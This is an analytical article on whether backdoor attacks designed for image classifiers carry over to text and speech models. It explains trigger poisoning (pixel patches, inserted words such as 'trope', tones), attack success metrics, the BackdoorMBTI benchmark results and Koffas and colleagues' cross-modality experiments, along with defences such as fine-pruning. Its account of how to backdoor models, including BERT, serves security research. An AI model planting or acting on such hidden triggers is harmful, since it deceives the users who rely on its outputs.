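# Do backdoor attacks designed for image models transfer to text and speech models, and do they succeed more strongly there?

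## What a backdoor trigger is and how its success is measured

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally on ordinary inputs but give an output the attacker chose on any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small patch of pixels in a photograph, a certain word in a film review or a short tone in a recording. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by tampering with the model's training examples. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and most later attacks also targeted images. Researchers have since rebuilt some of these image attacks for text and speech, where a few studies report success rates as high as on images, or higher. How meaningful these comparisons are depends on what inputs each study used and what it counted as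 a success, and studies differ on both more than their shared terms suggest.

A backdoor is a weakness that somebody has put into a model. It differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to exploit a weakness already in an honestly trained model and make it give a wrong answer.

### Poisoning the training data

Suppose a company is training a classifier on 50,000 small photographs in ten equal classes, one of which is "bird". An attacker picks "bird" as the target class and a black-and-white square of 3×3 pixels as the trigger. They take 500 random training photographs, mostly of other things such as cats, ships and trucks, stamp the square in the corner of each, change the labels to "bird" and return the pictures to the training set. The company then trains its model as usual. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors, and in the altered pictures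 the square predicts the label "bird" while the objects mostly don't, so the model learns to associate the square with "bird". Once the model is in use, the attacker can stamp the square on any picture to have it classified as "bird".

Gu and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as one of the triggers. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The poisoned networks failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and their error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned network. Some filters in the first layer had become dedicated to detecting the trigger. On American street signs, the trigger was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and the networks classified between 90% and 94% of triggered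 stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attack also worked with a real Post-it note on a real stop sign, though this was tested on only one photograph.

Their attacker was a dishonest contractor who trains the model for the victim and can change anything in the process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few examples. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of 20 attacks, separate attacks that only poison data from those that control training, and class both image attacks described below as data poisoning.

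The 500 relabelled pictures make this a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the attacker stamps the trigger only on pictures of birds and leaves their labels alone. Attackers do this because wrong labels are easy to spot. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) poisoned 100 of 50,000 images, then used a classifier trained on only 1,024 trusted examples to rank the images by how badly their labels fitted. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 most suspicious.

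Clean labels make the attack much weaker, however. A stamped bird still looks like a bird, so the model can classify it correctly without learning the square. When Turner and colleagues restricted the standard attack to correctly labelled images, only one class passed 50% success, even at 25% poisoning. They then made the stamped birds harder to recognise, either by shifting them towards another class with a generative model or by adding small adversarial distortions, so that the model had to rely on the trigger. *NT-ML* (2025) still describes clean-label attacks as stealthier but less successful.

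The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that the attack succeeds more often as the rate rises from 1% to 10%, while accuracy on clean images barely falls.

Papers calculate the poisoning rate from different totals. Gu and colleagues added stamped copies and kept the originals, so a setting of 10% in their procedure poisons about 9.1% of the enlarged set. The difference is far larger for clean-label attacks. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) defines the rate as a share of the target class alone, so with ten equal classes, a rate of 10% is 1% of the data. The 25% in Turner and colleagues' experiment must also be a share of the target class, since each class of CIFAR-10, the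 photograph collection they used, holds only a tenth of the images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls the share of the whole dataset the poisoning ratio and the share of the target class the class poisoning ratio.

### BadNets and Blend

Two image attacks recur throughout the work on text and speech. BadNets, after the paper by Gu and colleagues, overwrites a small region:

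x' = (1 − m)x + m·t

Here x is the original image, t is an image of the trigger, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. A 3×3 trigger covers nine of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 image, or less than 1%. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of brightness 120 under a white part of the trigger becomes (1 − 1)·120 + 1·255 = 255. The same pixel outside the mask stays at (1 − 0)·120 + 0·t = 120.

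Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture:

x' = (1 − a)x + a·t

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pattern. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise as patterns. With a = 0.2, a pixel of 120 under a pattern pixel of 220 becomes 0.8·120 + 0.2·220 = 140. With a = 0.02 it becomes 122, a change nobody would notice. The pattern can change nearly all 1,024 pixels, but at a = 0.2 it can't change any of them by more than 51 steps.

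Replacing the mask m in the BadNets formula with the constant a gives the Blend formula. Chen and colleagues also tested a hybrid that blends a faint pair of glasses onto a face and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Wu and colleagues classify BadNets triggers as visible and local, and Blend triggers as invisible and global, though whether a Blend trigger is invisible depends on the settings. At a = 0.2, the cartoon was clearly visible as a watermark, while the noise was still hard to see.

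An attacker can use a different trigger strength at test time than in training, and this can greatly change the reported success rate. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker added 115 faces, blended with noise at a = 0.2, to the training data of a face-recognition model. With the same model and poisoned data, the attack succeeded on 1.83% of test images at a = 0.1, 53.74% at a = 0.2 and 97.43% at a = 0.5. A success rate for "Blend" is therefore hard to interpret without the test-time strength.

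### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. In Turner and colleagues' notation, with T for the operation that applies the trigger and f for the trained model:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

From a test set of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show birds, the evaluator sets aside the bird photographs and stamps the trigger on the other 9,000. If the model answers "bird" for 8,550 of them, the attack success rate (ASR) is 95%.

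Leaving out the real birds matters because a model with no backdoor would still label most of them "bird". Including them would give that model an attack success rate of around 10%, or around 50% in a task with two equal classes. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering images, text and audio, applies the trigger to every test item and removes those of the target class. The formula in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains* (Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) averages over all poisoned inputs and includes no such exclusion.

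Other definitions differ more. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) measures ASR only on test images from one chosen class, which is a different quantity under the same name. Chen and colleagues used a stricter test than most, counting a prediction only if the model's confidence exceeded 0.85.

A model with no backdoor still assigns some non-target inputs to the target class by mistake, so the baseline for attack success is above zero even when inputs that already belong to the target class are excluded. This baseline depends heavily on the number of classes. If a model misclassifies 10% of non-target inputs, the baseline is 10% in a two-class task, where every such mistake lands on the target class, and about 1.1% in a ten-class task with evenly spread mistakes. Sentiment analysis, a popular test for text attacks, often has just two classes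 (positive and negative), so its attack success rates start from a higher baseline than those on a typical ten-class image task.

A trigger tuned to resemble the target class can raise the attack success rate (ASR) even on a clean model. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reports ASRs of up to 0.9898 on backdoored models, but also up to 0.4565 on clean ones using the same kind of trigger. A good part of the higher figure may therefore not be due to the poisoning. Testing the triggered inputs on a clean model as well controls for this. In a related check, Chen and colleagues presented the wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, to the backdoored model and got an ASR of 0%.

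ASR needs to be read alongside clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, because a model that answered "bird" to every input would have an ASR of 100%. In the experiment with 115 noise-blended faces, the backdoored model's clean accuracy was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained on untouched data. Koffas and colleagues report the difference in clean accuracy between a backdoored model and one trained on clean data as the clean accuracy drop. If the drop were large, the victim would notice that something was wrong or simply discard the model.

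### What the model receives

Pictures, sentences and recordings all reach a neural network as arrays of numbers, but each is converted differently, and an attacker who poisons data usually alters it before the conversion.

Images go through little processing before they reach the model. A 32×32 colour photograph is an array of 3×32×32 = 3,072 pixel values, one for each position in each of three colour channels. Koffas and colleagues rescaled these values in the standard way and passed them to the model, so a change to a pixel was still present in the model's input.

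Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a number for each one and replaces that number with an embedding, a list of values that the model can adjust or that were trained in advance. Koffas and colleagues used a vocabulary of 10,000 words and fixed film reviews at 250 words each. One of their models gave every word 16 values, and another gave it 100 values from GloVe, a ready-made set of embeddings trained on six billion words. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so averaging two of them gives the number of an unrelated word. An attacker who can edit only the text therefore has no direct equivalent of mixing in 20% of a pattern, and has to insert, replace or rearrange whole words or characters.

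Recorded sound starts as a waveform, a series of air-pressure readings. At 16,000 readings a second, the rate in Koffas and colleagues' speech data, a one-second command is 16,000 numbers and can carry frequencies up to 8 kHz. Waveforms can be added together much as pixel values can, so a trigger can be blended into a recording. Many models, however, receive a compressed version of the waveform. This may be a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time, or mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a few numbers per slice that summarise the shape of the spectrum. Koffas and colleagues used MFCCs. The model can learn a trigger added to the recording only if the trigger survives that compression.

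The models differ as well. Four names come up repeatedly:

- A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across its input, so the same filter checks every position for the same local feature.
- ResNet is a deep CNN with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, which makes networks of many layers easier to train.
- A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sequence step by step and updates an internal memory as it goes.
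- BERT is a language model, trained in advance on a large body of text, that computes the vector for each token from the tokens on both sides of it.

Yu and colleagues used ResNet for images, BERT for text and a small CNN for speech. Koffas and colleagues used a nine-block ResNet and a smaller CNN for images, two CNNs for text, and a CNN and an LSTM for speech. Comparing modalities (kinds of input data) in either study therefore also means comparing different models, and usually different numbers of classes.

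### Three meanings of "transfer"

Researchers use "transfer" in at least three senses. In the weakest sense, someone adapts an attack designed for images by building a new trigger that plays the same part in text or audio, poisoning a new dataset and training a new model on it. The result is a migrated attack, whereas a native attack is tested on the kind of data it was designed for. Yu and colleagues migrated BadNets to text and Blend to audio.

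Transfer between models is a stronger claim, because the trigger or the backdoor itself moves from one model to another. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* tested four CNN designs as both trigger generators and victims, and found that the generator and victim did not need to share an architecture. A backdoor can also partly survive when a victim adapts a poisoned model to a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored American street-sign network on trigger-free pictures of Swedish signs. Its accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, while the accuracy of a clean network retrained in the same way fell from 72.7% to 70.2%. Both experiments used only images.

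In the most demanding sense, transfer happens across modalities inside a single model. For example, a backdoor learned from a trigger in images also activates when the trigger's counterpart appears in text. This requires a model that accepts both kinds of input and represents them in a related way. Training a model on videos with one trigger in the picture and another in the soundtrack would not demonstrate this kind of transfer, because the model could learn each trigger separately.

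Most published evidence concerns attack methods that were re-implemented for text or speech. For example, a high success rate for BadNets on text comes from a language model trained on poisoned sentences, with no image trigger involved.

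## The benchmark that reported strong migrated attacks in text and speech

The idea that image attacks work as well or better on text and speech gets much of its support from BackdoorMBTI, a benchmark and software toolkit that Yu and colleagues presented in 2025 at KDD, a data-mining conference. They built it to evaluate defences, so they needed models with working backdoors. They trained these on images, text and audio, and measured how often each attack succeeded before they applied any defence. Most of the text and audio attacks came from research on those kinds of data, which makes them better suited to testing defences than to comparing modalities.

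The benchmark is "multimodal" in that it covers images, sentences and recordings, but each model in the comparison accepts only one of these.

### How the benchmark works

Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for images, BERT on SST-2 for text, and a small CNN on SpeechCommands for audio. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", and SpeechCommands contains short recordings of single spoken words. They used a poisoning rate of 10% in all three.

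BackdoorMBTI's *Getting Started* guide describes a complete run of BadNets on CIFAR-10. This standard dirty-label attack uses a patch in the bottom right corner of the image and targets class 0, "airplane". The software saves every image with its training label, its original label, and a flag for whether it is poisoned.

Because the software keeps the original labels, it can also calculate the share of triggered inputs that the model still classifies correctly, which the toolkit calls robustness accuracy. If the ASR is 95% on images from the other nine classes, robustness accuracy can be at most 5%. If it is lower, the model assigned the remaining images to a third class, because of either the trigger or its ordinary mistakes.

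Users can also add noise to the data or corrupt some labels, to imitate the poor quality of real datasets. Noise in text means typing errors, swapped synonyms, shuffled words or paraphrased sentences. Yu and colleagues call the condition without either change "normal", and the success rates below come from it. The guide gives one example command per modality, but the image command uses clean data, the audio command adds noise and the text command adds wrong labels, so anyone who ran all three and compared the results would be comparing different conditions.

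### Success rates without a defence

| Data | Attack | First designed for | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | BadNets | Images | 94.86 |
| Images | BPP | Images | 83.22 |
| Images | SSBA | Images | 99.92 |
| Images | WaNet | Images | 99.37 |
| Text | BadNets | Images | 99.78 |
| Text | AddSent | Text | 100.00 |
| Text | LWP | Text | 100.00 |
| Text | SYNBKD | Text | 95.29 |
| Audio | Blend | Images | 95.64 |
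| Audio | DABA | Audio | 91.85 |
| Audio | GIS | Audio | 93.61 |
| Audio | UltraSonic | Audio | 91.96 |

The mean attack success rate is 98.8% for text, 94.3% for images and 93.3% for audio. So even at face value, these results support a higher success rate for text than for images, but not for audio.

Most of text's lead over images comes from one weak image attack. BPP, which reduces the number of colours in a picture as its trigger, succeeded on only 83.22% of images. Without it, the image mean rises to 98.05% and text's lead shrinks to 0.7 points. A fairer comparison removes the weakest attack from every group, which gives means of 99.9% for text, 98.05% for images and 93.7% for audio. Text then leads images by 1.9 points, and audio trails them by 4.3. Each group has only four attacks, so the means depend heavily on which ones Yu and colleagues included.

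BPP's low score may also be due more to the toolkit than to images. The original attack combines the colour reduction with contrastive adversarial learning, a training procedure that helps the model learn such a subtle trigger. The run in the toolkit's guide poisons a dataset and then trains an ordinary model on it. If Yu and colleagues ran BPP that way, they tested a weaker attack than the one its inventors proposed.

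The four audio results are close together, from 91.85% to 95.64%. All are lower than the image results for SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, and WaNet, which slightly warps the picture. Only Blend's audio result is higher than BadNets' image result.

### What the benchmark compares like for like

Of the eight text and audio attacks, only BadNets on text and Blend on audio are migrated. The other six are native, so their success rates don't show whether an image attack transfers. AddSent, for example, has a 100% success rate, but it works by inserting a fixed sentence into a review and was designed for text.

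These results don't include Blend on images, so its 95.64% on audio could be higher or lower than what it would have scored on CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rate. Scores from other studies aren't a safe substitute, because Blend's success depends heavily on the strength of the pattern at test time.

The migrated attacks can be compared with the native ones, however, because within each modality the dataset and model are the same. Blend's 95.64% was the best of the four audio results, about three points above the native mean of 92.5%. BadNets came third of four on text, but its 99.78% was still above the native mean of 98.4%, which SYNBKD pulls down. At 10% poisoning, simple attacks borrowed from images did about as well as attacks designed for text or audio. This does not show that the migrated attacks succeed more often than they do on images. The comparison also leaves out stealth, the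 main advantage claimed for several of the native attacks. SYNBKD, for example, rewrites a sentence in a particular grammatical form, which a reader is less likely to notice than a stray word.

BadNets is the only attack in the table with results in two modalities. It succeeded 94.86% of the time on images and 99.78% on text, a difference of 4.9 points. The difference looks larger when measured by failures, with about 51 per thousand images and two per thousand sentences.

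These two experiments share little beyond the name and the poisoning rate. The text version inserts a fixed word instead of a patch, and nobody knows how to make a word as conspicuous to BERT as a given patch is to ResNet-18. BERT has also already been trained extensively on other text, while the toolkit's guide trains ResNet-18 from random weights.

Even the shared poisoning rate of 10% changes the two datasets differently. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 of them in the target class. If the attacker takes 5,000 images from the other nine classes and relabels them, the target class doubles in size and half of its images carry the trigger. In a task with two equal classes, the same rate enlarges the target class from 50% to 60% of the data, so only a sixth of its examples carry the trigger. The attacker also removes about 11% of the images from each of the other CIFAR-10 classes,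 but 20% of the sentences from the other class in SST-2. It's hard to say in advance which arrangement makes the trigger easier to learn.

### Conflicting results for BadNets on images

The 4.9-point lead depends on the 94.86% figure for images. In their appendix, Yu and colleagues report several other results for the same attack, and most are much higher.

One series of eight runs varied the length of training, using BadNets with ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 10% poisoning. The ASR was at least 99.96% in every run. It was already 99.96% after one epoch (one pass through the training data), when the model classified only 49.41% of clean images correctly. After 50 epochs, the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was 83.77%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model learns the trigger quickly and strongly while it is still bad at recognising objects.

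Tests with random noise in the images gave much the same result. After ten epochs, the ASR stayed between 99.90% and 100% across nine combinations of noise mean and variance.

Another series of runs varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 50%. The appendix doesn't name the attack or dataset, but the results fit BadNets on CIFAR-10. The ASR at a poisoning rate of 8% was 94.86%, the same as the BadNets figure in the main results. This may be a coincidence, or the main figure may come from a run at 8% instead of the stated 10%. The ASR at 10% was 95.74%, so a mix-up would have lowered the reported ASR for BadNets on images by less than one percentage point.

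| Image BadNets at a stated rate of 10% | ASR (%) | Lead of text BadNets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 94.86 | 4.92 |
| Series with varying poisoning rate | 95.74 | 4.04 |
| Series with varying noise, nine runs | 99.90 to 100 | −0.22 to −0.12 |
| Series with varying training length, eight runs | 99.96 to 100 | −0.22 to −0.18 |

The text lead disappears against the last two series, and images are ahead by a negligible margin. Chance can't explain the gap between the seventeen runs with an ASR of 99.9% or more and the two runs around 95%, so some setting must differ between them.

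The poisoning rate doesn't explain why the trigger was hard to learn in this series. Raising the rate increased the ASR from 75.4% at 0.5% poisoning (250 of 50,000 images) to 85.29% at 1% and 92.68% at 4%, but the ASR levelled off well below that of the other runs. Even at 50% poisoning, five times the standard rate, it was only 98.5%, and clean accuracy had dropped from 77.46% to 69.84%.

Insufficient training doesn't explain the difference either. The ten-epoch run in the training-length series reached 75.01% clean accuracy, slightly below the 76.33% of the run with 10% poisoning in the poisoning-rate series. Although their clean accuracy was similar, one model missed none of the triggered images and the other missed about one in 23.

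The toolkit's code suggests other possible explanations. According to BackdoorMBTI's *Adding New Attacks*, the software loads the BadNets trigger from an image file that the user specifies in a setting, resizes it to fit the input and lays it over the photograph. The patch's size, position and colours depend on that file, so two runs can both be labelled "BadNets at 10%" but use different triggers. A smaller or duller patch would be harder for the model to detect.

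Another candidate is data augmentation, which means randomly shifting, cropping or flipping training images to add variety. The guide's example doesn't use it. If Yu and colleagues randomly cropped images after stamping the patch in some runs, some poisoned images would have lost part or all of the corner patch but kept the false label. The patch would then appear less often and less consistently in the training data, which would also include ordinary cats and trucks labeled "airplane".

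The method of counting successes could matter too, but only a little. The toolkit has a switch called "pop", which removes the target class from the data. BackdoorMBTI has it on by default, in line with the procedure that Yu and colleagues describe, while the example in BackdoorMBTI's quick-start guide turns it off. With the switch off, the 1,000 airplanes among the 10,000 test images count as successes whenever the model recognises them. A true ASR of 94.86% would then come out as

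(0.9486 × 9,000 + 1,000) / 10,000 = 95.4%,

assuming that the model gets every airplane right. The half-point is far too small to explain a rise to 99.96%. With two equal classes the same slip would do more damage: an ASR of 95.29% on text would turn into 97.6%. A comparison that left the switch off throughout would thus favour text.

The trigger file and augmentation seem the most likely causes, though the appendix doesn't directly support either. Other signs suggest that the settings changed between experiments. The appendix lists the same settings for the noise series and the training-length series, but after ten epochs the models trained with noise had a clean accuracy of 82% to 84%, compared with 75% for the model trained without it. Noise is unlikely to improve accuracy by seven points or more, so something else probably changed too. The guide uses 10 epochs in its script and 100 in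 its command-line example.

Changing an unrecorded setting moved the image BadNets result by four or five points, as much as the whole difference between images and text, so the size of this effect matters more to the comparison than its exact cause. Text BadNets was already at 99.78%, so no image result could have fallen far behind it once the patch worked properly.

Lower poisoning rates would better show how the two versions of BadNets differ. At 10%, both can get close to the maximum ASR, which hides real differences in vulnerability. At 0.5%, the image attack failed on a quarter of its inputs, so the text attack could do much better or worse. But Yu and colleagues' appendix has no matching series for text or audio.

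### Correcting for the chance floor

Text has a higher chance baseline than images because SST-2 has two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. A simple correction shows how much this affects the results.

Suppose that the trigger works on a share s of the non-target inputs, and the model always gives the attacker's answer on those. On the remaining share, 1 − s, the model ignores the trigger and behaves as a clean model would, which means that it picks the target class by mistake at the rate f. The measured ASR is the sum of the two:

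ASR = s + (1 − s)·f

Solving for s gives the corrected success rate:

s = (ASR − f) / (1 − f)

Teachers use the same formula to correct multiple-choice tests for guessing.

The rate f has to be estimated from the models' ordinary errors. BERT's error rate on SST-2 was about 14%. If it misclassifies positive and negative sentences equally often, f is about 0.14. For CIFAR-10, a clean accuracy of 76.33% means an error rate of 23.67%. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, f is 0.2367 / 9, or about 0.026. The image model makes more errors than the text model, but in few of them does it predict the target class.

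For BadNets on text, the correction is

(0.9978 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.9974,

and for BadNets on images it is

(0.9486 − 0.026) / (1 − 0.026) = 0.9472.

The text result falls by 0.04 points and the image result by 0.14, so the lead of text grows from 4.9 points to 5.0. SYNBKD falls more, from 95.29% to 94.5%, which puts it just below BadNets on images. AddSent and LWP stay at 100%. The mean falls from 98.8% to 98.6% for text and from 94.3% to 94.2% for images, so the gap between them is still 4.4 points.

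The correction changes little because all these attacks rarely fail. It divides the failure rate, 1 − ASR, by 1 − f, which for text multiplies an already tiny rate by about 1.16. The chance floor would matter much more for a weak attack. On SST-2, a measured ASR of 50% would correspond to a corrected rate of only 42%.

The assumption that errors are evenly spread is questionable, since a sentiment model may well misread negative sentences more often than positive ones. This hardly matters for BadNets, whose corrected rate on text would still be 99.7% even if f were 0.30, more than double the estimate. At the same f, SYNBKD's corrected rate would fall to 93.3%. The SYNBKD figure also calls for caution because the attack's trigger rewrites the whole sentence, and a clean model might make more mistakes on awkward paraphrases than on the original reviews. Measuring f properly would mean testing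 a clean model on the rewritten sentences.

So the different number of classes can't explain why the attacks did better on text in the main results. The unexplained variation between image runs is a much stronger reason to doubt that difference.

### Image defences on text and audio models

BackdoorMBTI's *Defenses* page lists nine defences, of which six work on all three modalities and three on images only. Fine-tuning, the simplest, trains the backdoored model further on clean data, and it lowered the ASR in every modality. The chance floor is about 14% on text (SST-2) but only about 2% on images (CIFAR-10), so an ASR of 18% after fine-tuning can mean that the defence worked on text but failed on images. BadNets still had an ASR of 18% on text, but a model with no backdoor and an overall error rate of about 14% would reach the same ASR if it misread 18% of the non-target sentences and 10%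 of the others. On images, ten epochs of fine-tuning brought the ASR of BadNets from nearly 100% down to between 0.3% and 3.9% in the training-length series. In the series with noise, 5% to 21% remained, with no clear relation to the amount of noise, so the backdoor had probably survived in part.

After two other defences, the ASR of several text models does not show whether text backdoors are harder to remove than image backdoors, because the defences destroyed the classifiers. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes what is left. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) looks for training examples that the model learns suspiciously fast, and then trains the model to unlearn them. Several text models still had a high ASR after these defences, but their clean accuracy was near 49% or 51%. SST-2 is split almost evenly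 between positive and negative sentences, so this is the accuracy of a model that gives the same answer to everything. Whether or not any trace of the backdoor remains, such a model has an ASR of 100% if its answer is the target class, and 0% if it is the other class, which makes the defence look perfect.

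## Experiments that vary the same trigger properties across images, text and sound

BackdoorMBTI tested mostly different attacks on each kind of data, and at a single poisoning rate. A better test of whether text or speech models are easier to backdoor than image models uses the same simple kind of trigger for each and varies its size, its position and the number of poisoned examples. Koffas and colleagues did this in 2023, before BackdoorMBTI appeared, and found that text models were the hardest of the three to attack.

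### The same design in three modalities

The image trigger was a 4×4, 8×8 or 12×12 square of random pixel values in one of four places. The text trigger was one to four words from a list that included "trope", "mythology" and "ruthless". The speech trigger was a high-pitched 7 kHz tone lasting 20 to 80 milliseconds. Koffas and colleagues put the words and the tone at the beginning, middle or end of the input. They trained two models on each dataset and ran both a dirty-label and a clean-label attack. The image experiments alone took 768 training runs.

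| Dataset | Classes | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate (%) | Share of input the trigger takes up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 50,000 | 25 to 850 | 0.05 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 50,000 | 25 to 850 | 0.05 to 1.7 | 2.0 to 18 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 20,000 | 50 to 200 | 0.25 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 96,000 | 250 to 1,000 | 0.26 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
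| Speech Commands, 10 words | 10 | about 13,600 | 50 to 200 | 0.37 to 1.5 | 2 to 8 |
| Speech Commands, 30 words | 30 | about 37,300 | 137 to 547 | 0.37 to 1.5 | 2 to 8 |

The percentages follow from the counts in the study. The poisoning rates are all far below the 10% that Yu and colleagues used. Clean accuracy hardly changed in any modality, and the largest drop for text was about 0.6 percentage points.

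### How many poisoned examples the attack needs

On both image datasets, the dirty-label attack had an ASR of 100% once the training data contained 300 poisoned images, or 0.6%. The next lower number that Koffas and colleagues tried was 25, so the real threshold could lie anywhere in between. (One of their tables lists 200 and 375 poisoned images where the text has 300 and 575, but the 0.6% they give fits 300.) For speech, the attack on the CNN was nearly perfect from 100 poisoned recordings, or about 0.7%, on the ten-word dataset, and the next lower number tried was 50. These steps are too coarse to show whether images or speech need less poisoning.

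Koffas and colleagues reached a 100% ASR on images with two different networks and very little poisoning. This makes it more likely that the BadNets runs in BackdoorMBTI conflict because some setting weakened the trigger in the series with varying poisoning rates, where the ASR never reached 100%.

The attacks succeeded less often on text. Their success rate on the simpler of the two text models, which averages over all the words in a review before classifying it, never passed 80%, even with false labels and the longest triggers. This reverses the order in the benchmark, where attacks succeeded more often on text. The 80% may also overstate the attack's success, because Koffas and colleagues' ASR formula counts inputs of the target class, which make up half of the IMDB reviews. The clean model classifies 87% of reviews correctly, so between 87% and 100% of the triggered target-class reviews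 would count as successes. If the experiments followed the formula literally, an overall score of 80% on IMDB would mean the attack worked on only 60% to 73% of the other reviews. An image score of 100% would be unaffected.

The low ceiling applies to one small network, and larger text models can be much easier to poison. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) examines models that describe program code in words. In most of its experiments, the ASR was zero at 0.01% poisoning but above 80% at 0.1%, a tenth of the highest rate Koffas and colleagues tried on text. At the same poisoning rate, a fixed trigger usually did better than one generated from a grammar, which did better than one written by a language model. One model, PLBART, had an ASR of just 9.4% with the language-model trigger at 0.1%. These models write free text instead of choosing a class, so their success rates aren't directly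 comparable with those on IMDB, but they suggest that resistance to small amounts of poison isn't a general property of text.

More poisoned examples made the attacks more successful in every modality. In speech, the LSTM was also easier to attack with the 30-word dataset than with the 10-word one. Koffas and colleagues suspect this is because the 30-word dataset contained more poisoned recordings at the same poisoning rate (at most 547, compared with at most 200).

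A more recent speech study, *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026), found the same direction of effect at much higher poisoning ratios. It used synthetic speech as the trigger. As the poisoning ratio increased, the attack success rate rose for all four speech models tested, but clean accuracy gradually fell. The trigger had little effect on a clean model, so the poisoning caused most of the success. However, the study's representative setting is a poisoning ratio of 0.6, so it is a poor guide to attacks that alter around 1% of the data.

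### Trigger size and position

Larger triggers generally raised the attack success rate (ASR) in all three modalities. For the dirty-label attack on images, this effect could be seen only with 25 poisoned examples, because with 300 or more even a 4×4 square worked every time. For speech, longer tones raised the ASR in almost every setting. For the simple text model, the ASR rose roughly linearly with the number of trigger words.

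A longer series of trigger lengths for text shows a different pattern. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, planted backdoors in several modalities to test a detection method. In one experiment, they trained an LSTM to sort consumer complaints into ten classes and tried triggers of 1 to 15 words. One word gave an ASR of 69.86%, two words gave 98.09%, and every longer trigger fell between 97.44% and 99.97%, so nearly all the gain from lengthening the trigger came from the second word. They chose new random words and positions for each length, which probably explains why three words did slightly worse than two, and eleven worse than ten. The jump from one word to two is far too big to dismiss as chance variation, but an unlucky choice of word or position could have exaggerated it.

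Gao and colleagues' results for noise in speech are less regular. Noise lasting 300, 500 and 700 milliseconds gave ASRs of 96.45%, 95.27% and 95.91%, and noise over the whole second gave 98.36%. The shorter bursts also started at different times, so length and position changed together. Extra length made more difference with Koffas and colleagues' tones, which lasted 20 to 80 milliseconds.

A larger trigger can raise the ASR even without poisoning. *DeBackdoor* (2025), which proposes a way to detect backdoored image models, reports that a search for effective triggers succeeds even on clean models if the trigger may change enough of the image, for example by covering half of it. Koffas and colleagues' largest square covers only 14% of a CIFAR-10 image and contains random, unoptimised values, so this effect is probably small in their results.

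The trigger's position had little effect on images, as expected with convolutional networks, although there were some differences at 25 poisoned examples. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, a 4×4 square at the middle left already had a high ASR. For speech, the CNN was equally vulnerable to a tone at the beginning, middle or end, while the LSTM was most vulnerable to one at the end. Koffas and colleagues suggest that the spoken words may not be centred in the one-second clips, which would make the LSTM rely more on the later part of each clip.

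The best trigger position depended on the text model. With GloVe embeddings, a trigger at the end worked best, especially at 0.25% poisoning, where two words at the end could be much more effective than the same words elsewhere. With the simple model, no position worked best on AG News, and the end was the worst position on IMDB, although it was the best for the GloVe model trained on the same reviews.

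### Clean-label attacks

When poisoned examples kept their correct labels, the attack was mostly weak, as Turner and colleagues had found for images. On Fashion-MNIST, poisoning more images improved the attack little or not at all. CIFAR-10 was considerably more vulnerable, perhaps because the trigger could use all three colour channels of its images. On CIFAR-10, the attack with the 4×4 square improved with every increase in the number of poisoned images, but the attack with the 12×12 square did not improve noticeably after 575.

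In speech, the clean-label attack failed with both models, apart from a slight rise in success with long tones for the CNN on the 30-word dataset. A shortage of poisoned examples can't fully explain this. If the ten words are about equally common, 200 poisoned recordings make up around 15% of the target class, and in the 30-word dataset 547 make up more than 40%. The attack worked better on IMDB, where 200 reviews are only 2% of the target class. Text was therefore the weakest modality for dirty-label attacks but not for clean-label ones.

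AG News was harder to attack than IMDB, especially with GloVe embeddings. Koffas and colleagues argue that a model trained on news relies less on the trigger because most words in a short news article indicate its topic, while only a few words in a long review express a judgement.

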